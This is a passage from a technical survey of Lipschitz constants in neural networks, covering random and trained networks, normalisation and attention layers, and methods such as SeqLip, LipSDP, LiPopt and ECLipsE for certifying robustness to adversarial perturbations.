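The stretch of 7.4 applies at one fixed input, and some rare input might produce a much steeper slope. Geuchen and colleagues studied this possibility for networks with d inputs, L hidden layers of N units each, and a single output. They drew all the weights independently, with variance 2/N for the hidden weights and variance 1 for the output weights.

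For one hidden layer, they proved that the Euclidean Lipschitz constant lies between √d/(4√2) and C√d with high probability, where C does not depend on the network. The theorem allows any width and any biases independent of the weights, but the probability is close to 1 only if d and N are both large.

The product bound grows with the width even though the true constant does not. With d = 784 and N = 78,400, the first matrix has a norm of about 1.56 and the output weights have length 280, so the product is about 436. The slope at a typical input is about √784 = 28. Most of the difference comes from misalignment between the two layers' weights. The first matrix can move the hidden layer in at most 784 of its 78,400 dimensions, and only about a tenth of the length of the random output weight vector lies in those dimensions.

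For deeper networks, Geuchen and colleagues proved a lower bound of √d/4, which holds with high probability if N is at least a constant times dL² and the biases have symmetric distributions. Their upper bound on the average Lipschitz constant is

C · (2√2)^L · √L · √ln(eN/(d + 1)) · √d,

for N greater than d + 2 and arbitrary independent biases. The factor (2√2)^L comes from a step in the proof that multiplies the spectral norms of the layers. The theorem therefore left open whether the true constant also grows exponentially with depth.

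In sufficiently wide networks, it does not. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved that without biases the Euclidean Lipschitz constant lies, with high probability, between two fixed multiples of

√(d · ln(eL)).

Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by 1.8. The nine extra layers multiply the product bound by about 11,600.

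The proof of the upper bound in this result uses two facts about wide random layers. First, at any fixed input, the hidden layers together stretch a perturbation by at most a constant factor. Second, when the input moves a short distance, only a small share of the units switch on or off. The gradient therefore cannot differ much between nearby inputs, so it is enough to bound it at a finite set of points spread over the unit sphere. In a network without biases, a bound on the sphere is enough for all inputs, because multiplying an input by a positive number does not change which units are on.

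Dirksen and colleagues also proved that the gradient at a fixed input has length of order √d. The steepest slope anywhere in such a network is therefore at most C√ln(eL) times the slope at a typical input, where C is a constant. For these networks, unlike for the ramp, a local Lipschitz constant would not be much smaller than the true global one.

Biases weaken the upper bound. If they are drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution, such as the normal distribution, Dirksen and colleagues obtain an upper bound of order √d (√L + √ln N). The lower bound stays the same for any biases, because far from the origin they are too small to affect most units, and the network's slopes there are nearly the same as without them.

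The main limitation is that the two-sided result requires the width N to be at least a constant times dL⁶ ln(eL). With 784 inputs and ten hidden layers, that expression is about 2.6 billion units per layer, before multiplying by the unknown constant. The theorem shows that depth does not inevitably make the product bound grow exponentially, but it gives no guarantee for a random network of ordinary size.

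### The adversarial distance of a random network

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) directly bounds the minimum adversarial distance for networks that choose between two classes by the sign of a single output. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional layers, skip connections and average pooling, with independent normal weights and biases. It applies to one fixed input, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers.

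In this limit the output is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Moving the input in a direction chosen without looking at the weights changes the output slowly. With high probability, the decision stays the same until the input has moved a distance comparable to its own length. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the best of all directions, which shortens the distance by a factor of about √n, where n is now the number of input values. The theorem states that, up to logarithmic factors, the minimum adversarial distance is at least of order

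‖x‖ / √n

with high probability. For an image whose values have typical size 1, ‖x‖ is about √n, so the Euclidean distance is roughly constant however many pixels the image has.

The architecture affects this bound only through the number of pixels that remain before the final fully connected layers. The bound does not include the variances of the weights or the number of layers. By contrast, each added random layer divides the radius from the product bound by 2.83.

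The theorem describes how the distance scales but is not a practical certificate. For a fully connected network with 784 inputs of size 1, its explicit formula gives, with 90% probability, a Euclidean radius of about 0.001, which is less than one grey level. De Palma and colleagues note that the constants in the proof are not sharp. The probability is over the random choice of weights, so the theorem does not certify any particular network.

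Attacks show that the scaling is right. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proved that for an input of length √d, one step of length about 1 along the gradient usually reverses the decision of a random network with one hidden layer. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proved a similar result for deeper networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended it to many other architectures of constant depth, which compute almost linear functions near the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the restriction on width and allowed other activation functions.

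De Palma and colleagues also attacked 200 random residual networks at ten random inputs each, for a range of image sizes. The median Euclidean distance stayed roughly constant as the images grew, as the theorem predicts. Training on MNIST or CIFAR-10 did not change the order of magnitude of the distances.

### Slack and real sensitivity

A single example can now separate the part of the product bound that reflects real sensitivity from the part that is slack. Take a random network with 784 inputs, ten hidden layers of 784 units and one output, using the variances of Geuchen and colleagues and no biases. The output weights have length about √784 = 28, so the product bound is

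28 × 32,768 = 917,504.

The slope at a typical input is about 28. This part of the product reflects real sensitivity, because an attacker who follows the gradient changes the output about 28 times as much as a random step of the same size would.

The factor of 32,768 is how loose the bound is at a typical input. Inactive units contribute a factor of about 27, and misalignment between the hidden layers contributes about 168. The remaining 7.4 comes from the output weights, which point in a random direction and so rarely line up with the direction that the hidden layers stretch most. A few unusual inputs may have slopes well above 28. The theorem of Dirksen and colleagues would limit these slopes, but this network is far too narrow for it to apply.

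For an input of length 28, the output also has a typical size of 28. The product bound then certifies a radius of 28/917,504, or about 0.00003, which is less than a hundredth of one grey level. Dividing the output by the slope at that input gives a distance of about 1, which is consistent with the attacks. This estimate isn't a certificate, because the slope may change before the output reaches zero. But in a network wide enough for the theorem of Dirksen and colleagues, dividing the output by the true Lipschitz constant would certify a radius of order 1/√ln(eL), which shrinks very slowly with depth. The certificate therefore becomes trivial in these networks because the product bound overestimates the Lipschitz constant, not because dividing by a global constant is too crude.

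## Trained networks and modern layer types

In wide random networks, the product bound grows exponentially with depth while the true Lipschitz constant hardly grows. Training changes the weights, so trained networks could behave differently. Nobody can compute the exact constant of a large trained network, but it lies between the steepest gradient found at any tested input and the product bound.

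### The gap during and after training

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured upper and lower limits on the Lipschitz constant for classifiers trained without special control of their slopes. For the lower limit, they computed the largest stretch in any direction at each training input and took the highest value.

ResNet-50 is a residual network with 50 layers of weights. On ImageNet, its two limits, the product bound and the largest gradient, differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product bound was already about 10^27 before training, equivalent to a factor of only 3.5 in each layer. Training then widened the gap. In Khromov and Singh's fitted trends, the product bound grew about 19-fold between the 60th and 90th passes through the training set, while the largest gradient grew by about a fifth.

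Khromov and Singh also checked whether their lower limit was far too low. For the smaller ResNet-18, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest gradients and averaged every pair. The gradients at the averaged images were larger overall, but by less than a factor of two. In a problem with only two input numbers, they could search the whole input region. The steepest slope among a million points was 144, compared with 136 at the training points and a product bound of 389.

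To study depth, they trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST1D, a small dataset whose inputs are lists of 40 numbers. Their fitted trends give the following changes from two hidden layers to five:

| Quantity | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Product bound | × 1.3 | × 21 |
| Largest gradient | × 0.10 | × 6.4 |
| Ratio of the two | × 13 | × 3.3 |

The ratio grows with depth in both columns. Before training, it grows because the gradients shrink while the product bound barely changes. After training, both increase, but the bound increases faster. Much of the bound's increase therefore reflects steeper slopes.

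Training can leave the ratio of the product bound to the largest gradient almost unchanged, or even reduce it. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, the bound grew 66-fold during training and the largest gradient grew 63-fold. With 65,536 units, the bound grew only 10-fold and the gradient 40-fold, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its initial value.

The slopes themselves don't change steadily with width either. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest gradient rose from 148 to 756 as the first layer went from 5 to 10 channels, then fell to 106 at 40 channels. On CIFAR-100, both limits peaked near the smallest width at which the network could fit its training data.

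### Why larger margins do not help

The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margins grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. The easiest way to enlarge the margins is to enlarge the weights, but rescaling the scores leaves every certified radius unchanged. For example, in a ReLU network with five weight matrices and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies both the scores and the product bound by 32.

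A certified radius grows only if the margin grows faster than the bound. It can shrink in networks trained with a squared-error loss. This loss pushes the correct score towards 1 and the others towards 0, so the margin on a training image settles near 1. Khromov and Singh found that the product bound nevertheless kept growing late in training, by a factor of about 1.7 each time the training time doubled.

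Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, models how the product bound evolves under stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and includes a proposition on its unbounded growth near convergence. For ResNet-50, the margins were too small even at the start of training. The bound was already 10^27, so certifying a change of one grey level would take a margin above 10^24.

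### Residual blocks

A residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a short stack of layers called the branch. If the branch has Lipschitz constant c, moving x by a distance ε changes the first term by ε and the second by at most cε, so the block's constant is at most 1 + c. For a stack of fifty blocks with c = 0.5, the bound is 1.5^50, or about 6 × 10^8.

The bound is exact if g(x) = x/2, since each block then multiplies its input by 1.5 and fifty blocks multiply it by about 6 × 10^8. If g(x) = −x/2, each block halves its input, but c is still 0.5 and the bound is the same, because the formula accounts for the size of the branch's output but not its direction.

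Different blocks can also stretch different directions. Suppose the network has fifty coordinates, and block k adds half of relu(x_k) to coordinate k and leaves the others unchanged. Only one block stretches each coordinate, by a factor of at most 1.5, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1.5. The bound multiplies the factors from all fifty blocks, as if they could all stretch the same perturbation.

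This bound stays small even in a deep network if the branch constants have a small sum, because the product of the factors 1 + c is at most e raised to that sum. For example, if fifty branches each have constant 0.02, the sum is 1 and the bound is 2.7. This is why some redesigned architectures shrink each branch as they add blocks.

### Batch normalisation at inference

A batch-normalisation layer shifts and rescales each feature z separately:

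y = a(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + b.

The network learns a and b. During training, μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance over the current batch of images. When the network classifies new images, the layer uses values of μ and σ² recorded during training, so each feature has a fixed gain, |a|/√(σ² + ε). The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest of these gains.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With the common choice ε = 10^-5 and a = 1, the gain is about 1 when the recorded variance is 1, 95 when it is 0.0001, and 316 when it is zero.

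Some of this gain only compensates for small weights in the layer before. Suppose two features each have variance 1, and a weight matrix multiplies one by 10 and the other by 0.1. The normalisation layer then has gains of 0.1 and 10. Together the two layers leave both features unchanged, apart from a constant shift and the tiny effect of ε, but multiplying their separate constants gives 10 × 10 = 100.

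We can remove this loss by combining the two layers into one matrix before computing its norm. Khromov and Singh bounded the normalisation layers separately, which may explain part of the gap they measured in ResNet-50.

### Normalised networks that are truly sensitive

When a feature has a small variance because its inputs nearly cancel, combining the layers doesn't help. The normalisation amplifies any change that breaks the cancellation.

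Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that this amplification can compound from layer to layer. They alternated weight matrices with batch normalisation and used no activation functions, although they also extended the result to ReLU networks. For every width of at least two, there are positive constants C and κ such that, at every depth m, some choice of orthogonal weight matrices gives the network a Lipschitz constant of at least

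C · e^(κm).

Since orthogonal matrices stretch nothing, all the growth comes from the normalisation.

A network with two features shows the mechanism. Suppose the two inputs x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the training data, with mean 0 and variance 1. A rotation by 30 degrees produces the features

0.866x₁ + 0.5x₂ and −0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂.

On the training data, these equal 1.366 and 0.366 times the common input. Normalisation divides them by 1.366 and 0.366 (ignoring ε), which restores the original values. Ten such layers therefore leave every training input unchanged, but when x₁ ≠ x₂, each layer doubles the difference between them, so ten layers multiply it by 1,024.

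The ten layers together act as one matrix with a spectral norm of about 2,050. The product bound uses the larger gain, 1/0.366 = 2.73, in every layer and gives about 23,000, which is 11 times too large. Even the exact norm is large, though, and the margins do not grow to match it because normalisation keeps the training features at their original size. If the output weights have length 1 and point in the most sensitive direction, a perturbation of about 0.0005 changes the decision on an input with a margin of 1.

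The theorem covers networks that normalise with the mean square of the current batch rather than recorded values, and a variant covers subtraction of the mean. The proof compares two exponentially close batches. The features are linearly dependent in the first batch, like the two equal features above, and very slightly independent in the second. The layers preserve the dependence in the first batch but spread the features of the second apart, until the two batches' outputs differ by a fixed amount.

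Soleymani and colleagues also proved that this difference can reverse a decision. With a suitable linear output layer, an input with a fixed margin has an adversarial perturbation whose size shrinks exponentially with depth. A tighter calculation cannot certify a radius larger than this perturbation, because the perturbation already changes the decision.

The same network may be much more robust at other inputs, and a local constant could show this. Soleymani and colleagues compared random pairs of nearby inputs and found that the ratio of output distance to input distance stayed nearly flat as they added layers, at both the median and the 95th percentile. For the specially constructed pairs, the ratio grew exponentially.

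It is unclear how much of this sensitivity arises in ordinary training. The two-feature example requires x₁ and x₂ to agree exactly in the training data. If they typically differ by 1%, the difference becomes as large as the features themselves after about seven doublings. The recorded variances then include the difference, so later layers stop amplifying it, and the total amplification stays around 100 however many layers follow.

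Soleymani and colleagues looked for the effect in a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10. They treated each image as a matrix of pixels and compared noise that changed only its singular values with noise that also introduced new singular directions. At the same noise energy, the second kind reduced accuracy much more. This fits the theory but is indirect evidence, because the theorem concerns a matrix with one row per image in a batch, not the pixels of a single image. A network without normalisation might also tolerate one kind of noise better than the other.

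### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

The layers described so far apply fixed weights at inference. Self-attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input, computes some of its weights from the input itself. The input is a list of vectors called tokens, which may represent words or patches of an image. The output at position i is a weighted average,

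V Σ_j P_ij x_j, where P_ij is proportional to exp(x_i · A x_j).

V and A are weight matrices, and for each i the numbers P_ij add up to 1. The softmax turns the scores x_i · A x_j into the proportions P_ij. Luo and colleagues show that its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is only 1/2. The difficulty comes from the scores, which multiply one token by another.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, showed that this form of attention has no finite global constant. We can see why with three tokens that are single numbers, 0, s and −s, and with A = V = 1. The first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If we move it from 0 to a small number t, the weight on s rises and the weight on −s falls. The output becomes approximately

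(1 + 2s²)t/3.

With the same weight matrices, the slope is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as the other tokens move apart. Khromov and Singh therefore reported only gradient measurements for a vision transformer and no product bound.

### Bounded tokens and modified attention

A finite constant returns if every token has length at most r. Suppose no token moves by more than δ. Each score x_i · A x_j then changes by at most about 2‖A‖rδ, because either token can move. Changing the scores by at most η moves the average of the tokens by at most about rη, and the tokens' own movement adds at most δ. Applying this argument to small steps along the whole movement gives the attention layer a constant of at most

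‖V‖ (1 + 2‖A‖r²),

where we measure a change to the whole list by the largest movement of any token. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites a bound by Castin and colleagues for attention on such a ball and points out that practical inputs are always bounded.

In a deep transformer, the radius r must be valid at every layer. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) therefore first bounds the size of the activations, then uses these limits to bound the attention layers. If the limit on r is ten times too high, the r² term above is a hundred times too high, and the errors from successive layers multiply.

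Newhouse and colleagues trained a language model with 145 million parameters, modified so that a finite bound exists. It matched the accuracy of an unrestricted model, predicting about 39% of next tokens correctly, but its Lipschitz bound was 10^264. The largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, which they take as a sign that the bound is loose. The small activations support this by suggesting that the limits on r were too high, but they do not prove it, because normalised networks can keep their features at a fixed size and still have an exponentially large Lipschitz constant.

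The scaling of the scores also affects the bound. Transformers usually divide the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each token. If these entries have a root mean square of 1, then r² = d. With matrices of norm 1, the formula gives 1 + 2√d, which is 17 for d = 64. Dividing by d instead gives 3 for every d. Newhouse and colleagues use this scaling, following work by Large and colleagues, and multiply the layer's output by 1/3 to reduce its constant to 1. The resulting constant still depends on the size of the tokens.

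Kim and colleagues obtained a global constant by replacing the dot product with a distance, so that tokens far from x_i receive little weight. In the example with tokens 0, s and −s, weights proportional to exp(−(x_i − x_j)²) keep the slope of the first output at t = 0 below 1.7 for every s. A distant token with much weight would change the output a lot, but the weight falls faster than the distance grows. The method requires using the same matrix to transform both tokens before comparing them. Kim and colleagues proved that without this restriction, even distance-based attention can lack a finite constant.

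### Loose bounds, sensitive networks and missing bounds

A useless certificate can come from a loose bound on a stable network, a fairly accurate bound on a sensitive network, or a network with no finite global Lipschitz constant. The examples in the table show how these cases differ.

| Network | Certified radius from the product bound | Minimum adversarial distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten stacked ramps, margin 0.5 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |
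| Ten normalised layers, margin 1 | 0.00004 | 0.0005 |
| Dot-product attention, unbounded tokens | none | depends on the input |

A better calculation from the same weights can raise the radius to 0.5 for the ramps, but no calculation can raise it above 0.0005 for the normalised layers, where a larger radius requires different weights. For attention, we must either limit the tokens or change the layer to get a finite constant, which may still be loose or may reflect real sensitivity.

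For ResNet-50, the gradients near the training images suggest that the bound is extremely loose there. The true global Lipschitz constant could still be large if the gradients are larger far from those images.

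## What better computation from the same weights recovers

We need a smaller valid Lipschitz constant to recover the radius that the product bound loses on networks such as the stacked ramps. Several methods find one, but none computes the exact constant quickly for every network, and there is good evidence that no method can.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

To prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, Scaman and Virmaux showed that it contains another hard problem. Networks without biases, whose output weights all equal 1, are enough for the proof:

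g(x) = Σ_r relu(u_r · x).

The gradient at any input is the sum of the rows u_r of the units that are on. If the rows are linearly independent, we can turn on any set of units by choosing a positive value of u_r · x for each unit in the set and a negative value for the others, then solving for x. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector we can get by summing a subset of the rows.

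Rows can partly cancel, so adding one to a subset may lengthen or shorten the sum. A hundred rows have about 10^30 subsets, too many to check one by one. Squaring the length turns the search for the longest sum into maximising a convex quadratic function of variables between 0 and 1, which was already known to be NP-hard. A fast method for computing exact Lipschitz constants would also solve that problem.

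Jordan and Dimakis proved in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that the constant is hard even to approximate, at least when we measure perturbations by their largest entry or by the sum of their absolute entries. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any fixed c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description.

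This is consistent with the factor of 1.783 for one hidden layer. That factor compares the semidefinite program with the maximum over all activation patterns, which can be far above the true constant.

### What hardness leaves open

Both theorems concern the worst case. Every fast method must fail on some networks, but a particular trained network might not be one of them.

Jordan and Dimakis computed exact Lipschitz constants for small networks with LipMIP. This method gives each hidden unit a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Linear inequalities tie the variable to the unit's input, and the gradient passes through the unit only when the variable is 1. A mixed-integer solver searches for the steepest gradient, ruling out many activation patterns at a time. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

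For MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to tell 1s from 7s, the search took about 69 seconds on average. Trying all 2^60 patterns would have been impossible. Jordan and Dimakis don't expect the method to scale to large image classifiers.

### SeqLip: one hidden layer at a time

The SeqLip method of Scaman and Virmaux shrinks the search over activation patterns by treating each hidden layer separately. It starts from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, W = PΣQᵀ, where Qᵀ and P only rotate vectors and the diagonal matrix Σ stretches them by the singular values.

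Each middle matrix lies between two hidden layers. SeqLip splits its stretching into two equal factors, √Σ and √Σ, and assigns one to each neighbour. Hidden layer k then contributes the factor

max over S_k of ‖Σ̃_{k+1} Q_{k+1}ᵀ S_k P_k Σ̃_k‖,

where S_k holds the layer's slopes, and Σ̃ is √Σ for a middle matrix and Σ for the first and last. Multiplying these factors gives the bound. For two layers of 20 units, this means searching 2 × 2^20 patterns, or about two million, instead of 2^40.

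On the stacked ramps, SeqLip gives the exact answer. Each middle matrix has a single nonzero singular value, 2, and each hidden layer contributes a factor of |s₁ − s₂|, which is at most 1. The bound is therefore 1 at every depth. SeqLip is less accurate when matrices strongly stretch several directions, because the worst direction can differ between neighbouring factors.

Scaman and Virmaux also worked out the largest gain to expect from SeqLip when each weight matrix stretches one direction much more than the others and these directions are random. Without ReLUs, two random directions in n dimensions have a cosine of about 1/√n. The worst activation pattern keeps only the coordinates whose products have the same sign, so they no longer cancel and the alignment rises to 1/π, however wide the layer is. SeqLip can therefore improve on the product bound by a factor of about π per hidden layer,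 or π⁴ ≈ 97 for a network with five weight matrices and four hidden layers.

The measured gains were smaller. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, small enough that they could search a grid of inputs for the steepest slope:

| Weight matrices | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
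| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

For a network with ten weight matrices, SeqLip reduced the product bound by a factor of 7.8, but the result was still 144 times the steepest slope found.

For AlexNet, SeqLip lowered the constant from 3.62 × 10⁷ to 5.45 × 10⁶. The weights differed from those of Szegedy and colleagues, whose product was smaller. At a margin of 10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the new constant gives a radius of 1.3 × 10^-6, about 3,000 times smaller than one grey level. Scaman and Virmaux left open whether AlexNet's true constant is near these values.

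The AlexNet figure is also not a proven bound, because it relies on gradient ascent and on only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. The exhaustive version for small layers gives a valid bound.

### LipSDP: one matrix inequality for the whole network

In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced LipSDP. This method describes each hidden unit by an inequality that the unit always satisfies, rather than searching over patterns.

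Move the input by δ. Let z_r be the resulting change in the input to unit r, and h_r the change in its output. Since the activation's slope is between 0 and 1, h_r lies between 0 and z_r, so

h_r (z_r − h_r) ≥ 0.

For one hidden layer, z = Uδ and the score gap changes by v · h. Suppose we can find a number ρ and nonnegative multipliers λ_r such that

ρ‖δ‖² − (v · h)² − 2 Σ_r λ_r h_r (z_r − h_r) ≥ 0

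for all vectors δ and h, including combinations that the network can't produce. In the network itself, the sum is never negative. It follows that (v · h)² ≤ ρ‖δ‖², so √ρ is a Lipschitz constant.

The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in δ and h. It is nonnegative for all δ and h exactly when the symmetric matrix of its coefficients has no negative eigenvalues. That matrix is linear in ρ and the multipliers, so we can use a semidefinite program to find the smallest ρ.

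For the ramp, z₁ = z₂ = δ and v = (1, −1). Setting ρ and both multipliers to 1 turns the left-hand side into

(δ − h₁ − h₂)²,

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore proves a constant of 1, half the product bound. For a stack of ramps, adding the same identity for every copy again gives 1, at any depth.

In a deeper network, the sum includes every hidden unit, and the matrix has a row for each input and each hidden unit. For MNIST inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, it would have 11,024 rows. Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants that differ in the number of multipliers. LipSDP-Layer uses one for each hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one for each unit, and LipSDP-Network adds one for each pair of units.

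For a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 units, LipSDP-Neuron took 735 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 473. To handle deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split them into pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds. With five-layer pieces, LipSDP-Neuron bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units in 708 seconds. But multiplying the bounds brings back some of the product bound's looseness where the pieces join.

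On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that LipSDP-Neuron's bounds were nearly exact because they were close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. But in ReLU networks, this norm can exceed the Lipschitz constant. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) has slope 1, but the product of its two weight matrices is 2.

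### The error in the most precise variant

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that LipSDP-Network can give a constant that is too small. Its extra multipliers rely on a further inequality for each pair of units:

(h₁ − h₂)((z₁ − z₂) − (h₁ − h₂)) ≥ 0.

The slope limit doesn't guarantee this, because z₁, z₂, h₁ and h₂ are changes rather than points on one activation curve, and the two units can start from different parts of the curve. For example, if the first ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1, then z₁ = 1.5, z₂ = 1, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. The left-hand side is then −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

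Pauli and colleagues gave a counterexample, a network with one input and two hidden units that closely follows a cosine curve. Its steepest slope is about 1, but LipSDP-Network accepts any positive constant, however small, as a bound on that slope. The same thing happens on the ramp, where both units receive the same change, so z₁ − z₂ = 0 and the false inequality forces h₁ = h₂. The gap then appears unable to change, so any certified radius seems valid.

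Pauli and colleagues kept the other two variants, which do not use pairs of units. The error also affects some later work. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, 2022) broke LipSDP's large matrix into smaller ones without losing accuracy and added a setting for tighter estimates. Xu and Sivaranjani (*ECLipsE*, 2024) point out that the constant is valid only when that setting is zero.

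### LiPopt: proofs by polynomials

LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm, so using it for per-pixel perturbations requires multiplying the bound by √d. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) bounds the per-pixel constant directly. Its method, LiPopt, uses the polynomial obtained by writing the gradient as a sum over paths. For two hidden layers, each term of this polynomial multiplies two slopes and one pixel movement.

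After rescaling the pixel movements, every variable s lies between 0 and 1. A number L is an upper bound on the polynomial p if L − p is never negative. LiPopt proves this by writing L − p as a sum of products of factors s and 1 − s, with nonnegative coefficients. For the ramp, the two identities

1 − (s₁ − s₂) = (1 − s₁) + s₂
1 + (s₁ − s₂) = s₁ + (1 − s₂)

show that the slope lies between −1 and 1.

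Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations, so a linear program can find the smallest L. Allowing products of more factors can only lower the bound, which approaches the maximum over all activation patterns. But the number of products grows quickly. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 units, there are about 1.5 million products with up to two factors and 930 million with up to three.

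LiPopt reduces this number when each unit connects to only a few others. Latorre and colleagues trained an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and removed 95% of its weights without losing accuracy. For the score of the digit 8, they obtained these per-pixel constants:

| Method | Constant |
|---|---:|
| Steepest of 50,000 sampled gradients | 84.2 |
| LiPopt, up to four factors | 88.3 |
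| LiPopt, up to three factors | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite program | 98.8 |
| Product bound | 691.5 |

The semidefinite program extends Raghunathan and colleagues' program to two hidden layers by adding a variable for each product of slopes. The true Lipschitz constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3, so nearly all of the product bound's excess on this network came from how the bound was calculated. A better calculation raises the certified radius almost eightfold.

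Dense networks are harder to bound. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* reports that, in its 2022 tests, LiPopt with three factors ran out of memory on a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 units.

### Working through the layers in order

In LipSDP's matrix, each layer interacts only with the layers next to it. Xu and Sivaranjani used this to replace the single large matrix condition with one small condition for each layer.

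Geometrically, an input change of length 1 can produce a range of changes in each hidden layer, and both methods enclose that range in a simple shape. The product bound uses a ball and assumes that the next matrix stretches every direction as much as the one it stretches most. ECLipsE uses an ellipsoid, whose shape reflects which directions earlier layers stretched. The next matrix transforms the ellipsoid, and the multipliers for the next hidden layer determine a new ellipsoid around the result.

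For fixed multipliers, computing the bound layer by layer gives the same result as LipSDP. But ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers without accounting for weight matrices beyond the next one, so it can miss the best combination for the whole network.

A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, computes one multiplier per layer with a formula. With this formula, if the inputs to a hidden layer can change by at most r, the ellipsoid for its outputs extends to r in the worst direction and to at least r/√2 in every other direction. ECLipsE-Fast can therefore improve on the product bound by at most a factor of √2 per hidden layer.

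On ten stacked ramps, ECLipsE-Fast lowers the Lipschitz bound from 1,024 to 32, while ECLipsE lowers it to 1. In the wide random networks above, each layer multiplies the product bound by 2.83. ECLipsE-Fast can reduce this factor to 2 at best, so its bound still grows exponentially with depth.

ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast are much faster than LipSDP. For a network with n hidden layers of m units, the computation required grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE, and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. On random networks with 80 units per layer, LipSDP-Neuron failed to finish within 15 minutes at 30 layers. LipDiff, another attempt to make LipSDP faster, finished on networks with 50 layers but returned constants 10⁴ to 10⁶ times the product bound.

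The table lists the largest networks for which these papers describe a result. The gains were measured on different networks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Type of result | Gain over product bound | Large network tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqLip with gradient ascent | estimate | 6.6 on AlexNet | AlexNet | not given |
| LipSDP-Neuron | upper bound | 1.5 to 7.9 on small networks | 500 hidden layers of 100 units, in pieces | 708 s |
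| LiPopt | upper bound | 7.8 on a pruned network | layers of 300 and 100 units, 95% of weights removed | not given |
| ECLipsE | upper bound | close to LipSDP-Neuron | 100 weight matrices, 160 units per layer | under 30 min |
| ECLipsE-Fast | upper bound | at most √2 per hidden layer | 50 weight matrices, 1,000 units per layer | 16 s |
| LipMIP | exact, on a bounded region | 3.1 to 11 on small networks | three hidden layers of 20 units | 69 s |

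According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP can still handle only much smaller networks than the product bound can. Luo likewise describes convex relaxations and mixed-integer methods as giving much stronger guarantees but requiring considerably more computation.

### What an exact global constant would give

Hein and Andriushchenko's argument about ideal classifiers implies that even the exact global Lipschitz constant of a large network could give weak certificates.

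Take two classes and suppose the score gap is m throughout most of one class's region and −m throughout most of the other's. Between them, it falls from m to −m across a strip of width w. The slope there must reach at least 2m/w, so the certified radius at an input with margin m is at most

m / (2m/w) = w/2.

The formula does not include the distance from the input to the strip. On the ramp, m is 0.5 and w is 1, so the formula gives 0.5 whether x is 3 or 300.

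The narrowest transition between classes limits the radius at every input. Some handwritten 4s look very much like 9s, so a classifier needs a narrow transition to separate them. If the score gaps are flat elsewhere, that transition also limits the radius for a clearly written 0, even if no small change could turn the 0 into another digit.

The argument depends on the gaps being flat within each class. The function x − 0.5 makes the same decisions as the ramp, but its gap keeps growing with distance from the boundary. Its global constant of 1 certifies a radius of 2.5 at x = 3, which is the exact distance to the boundary. A network could in principle learn gaps like these, but ordinary training does not optimize for them.

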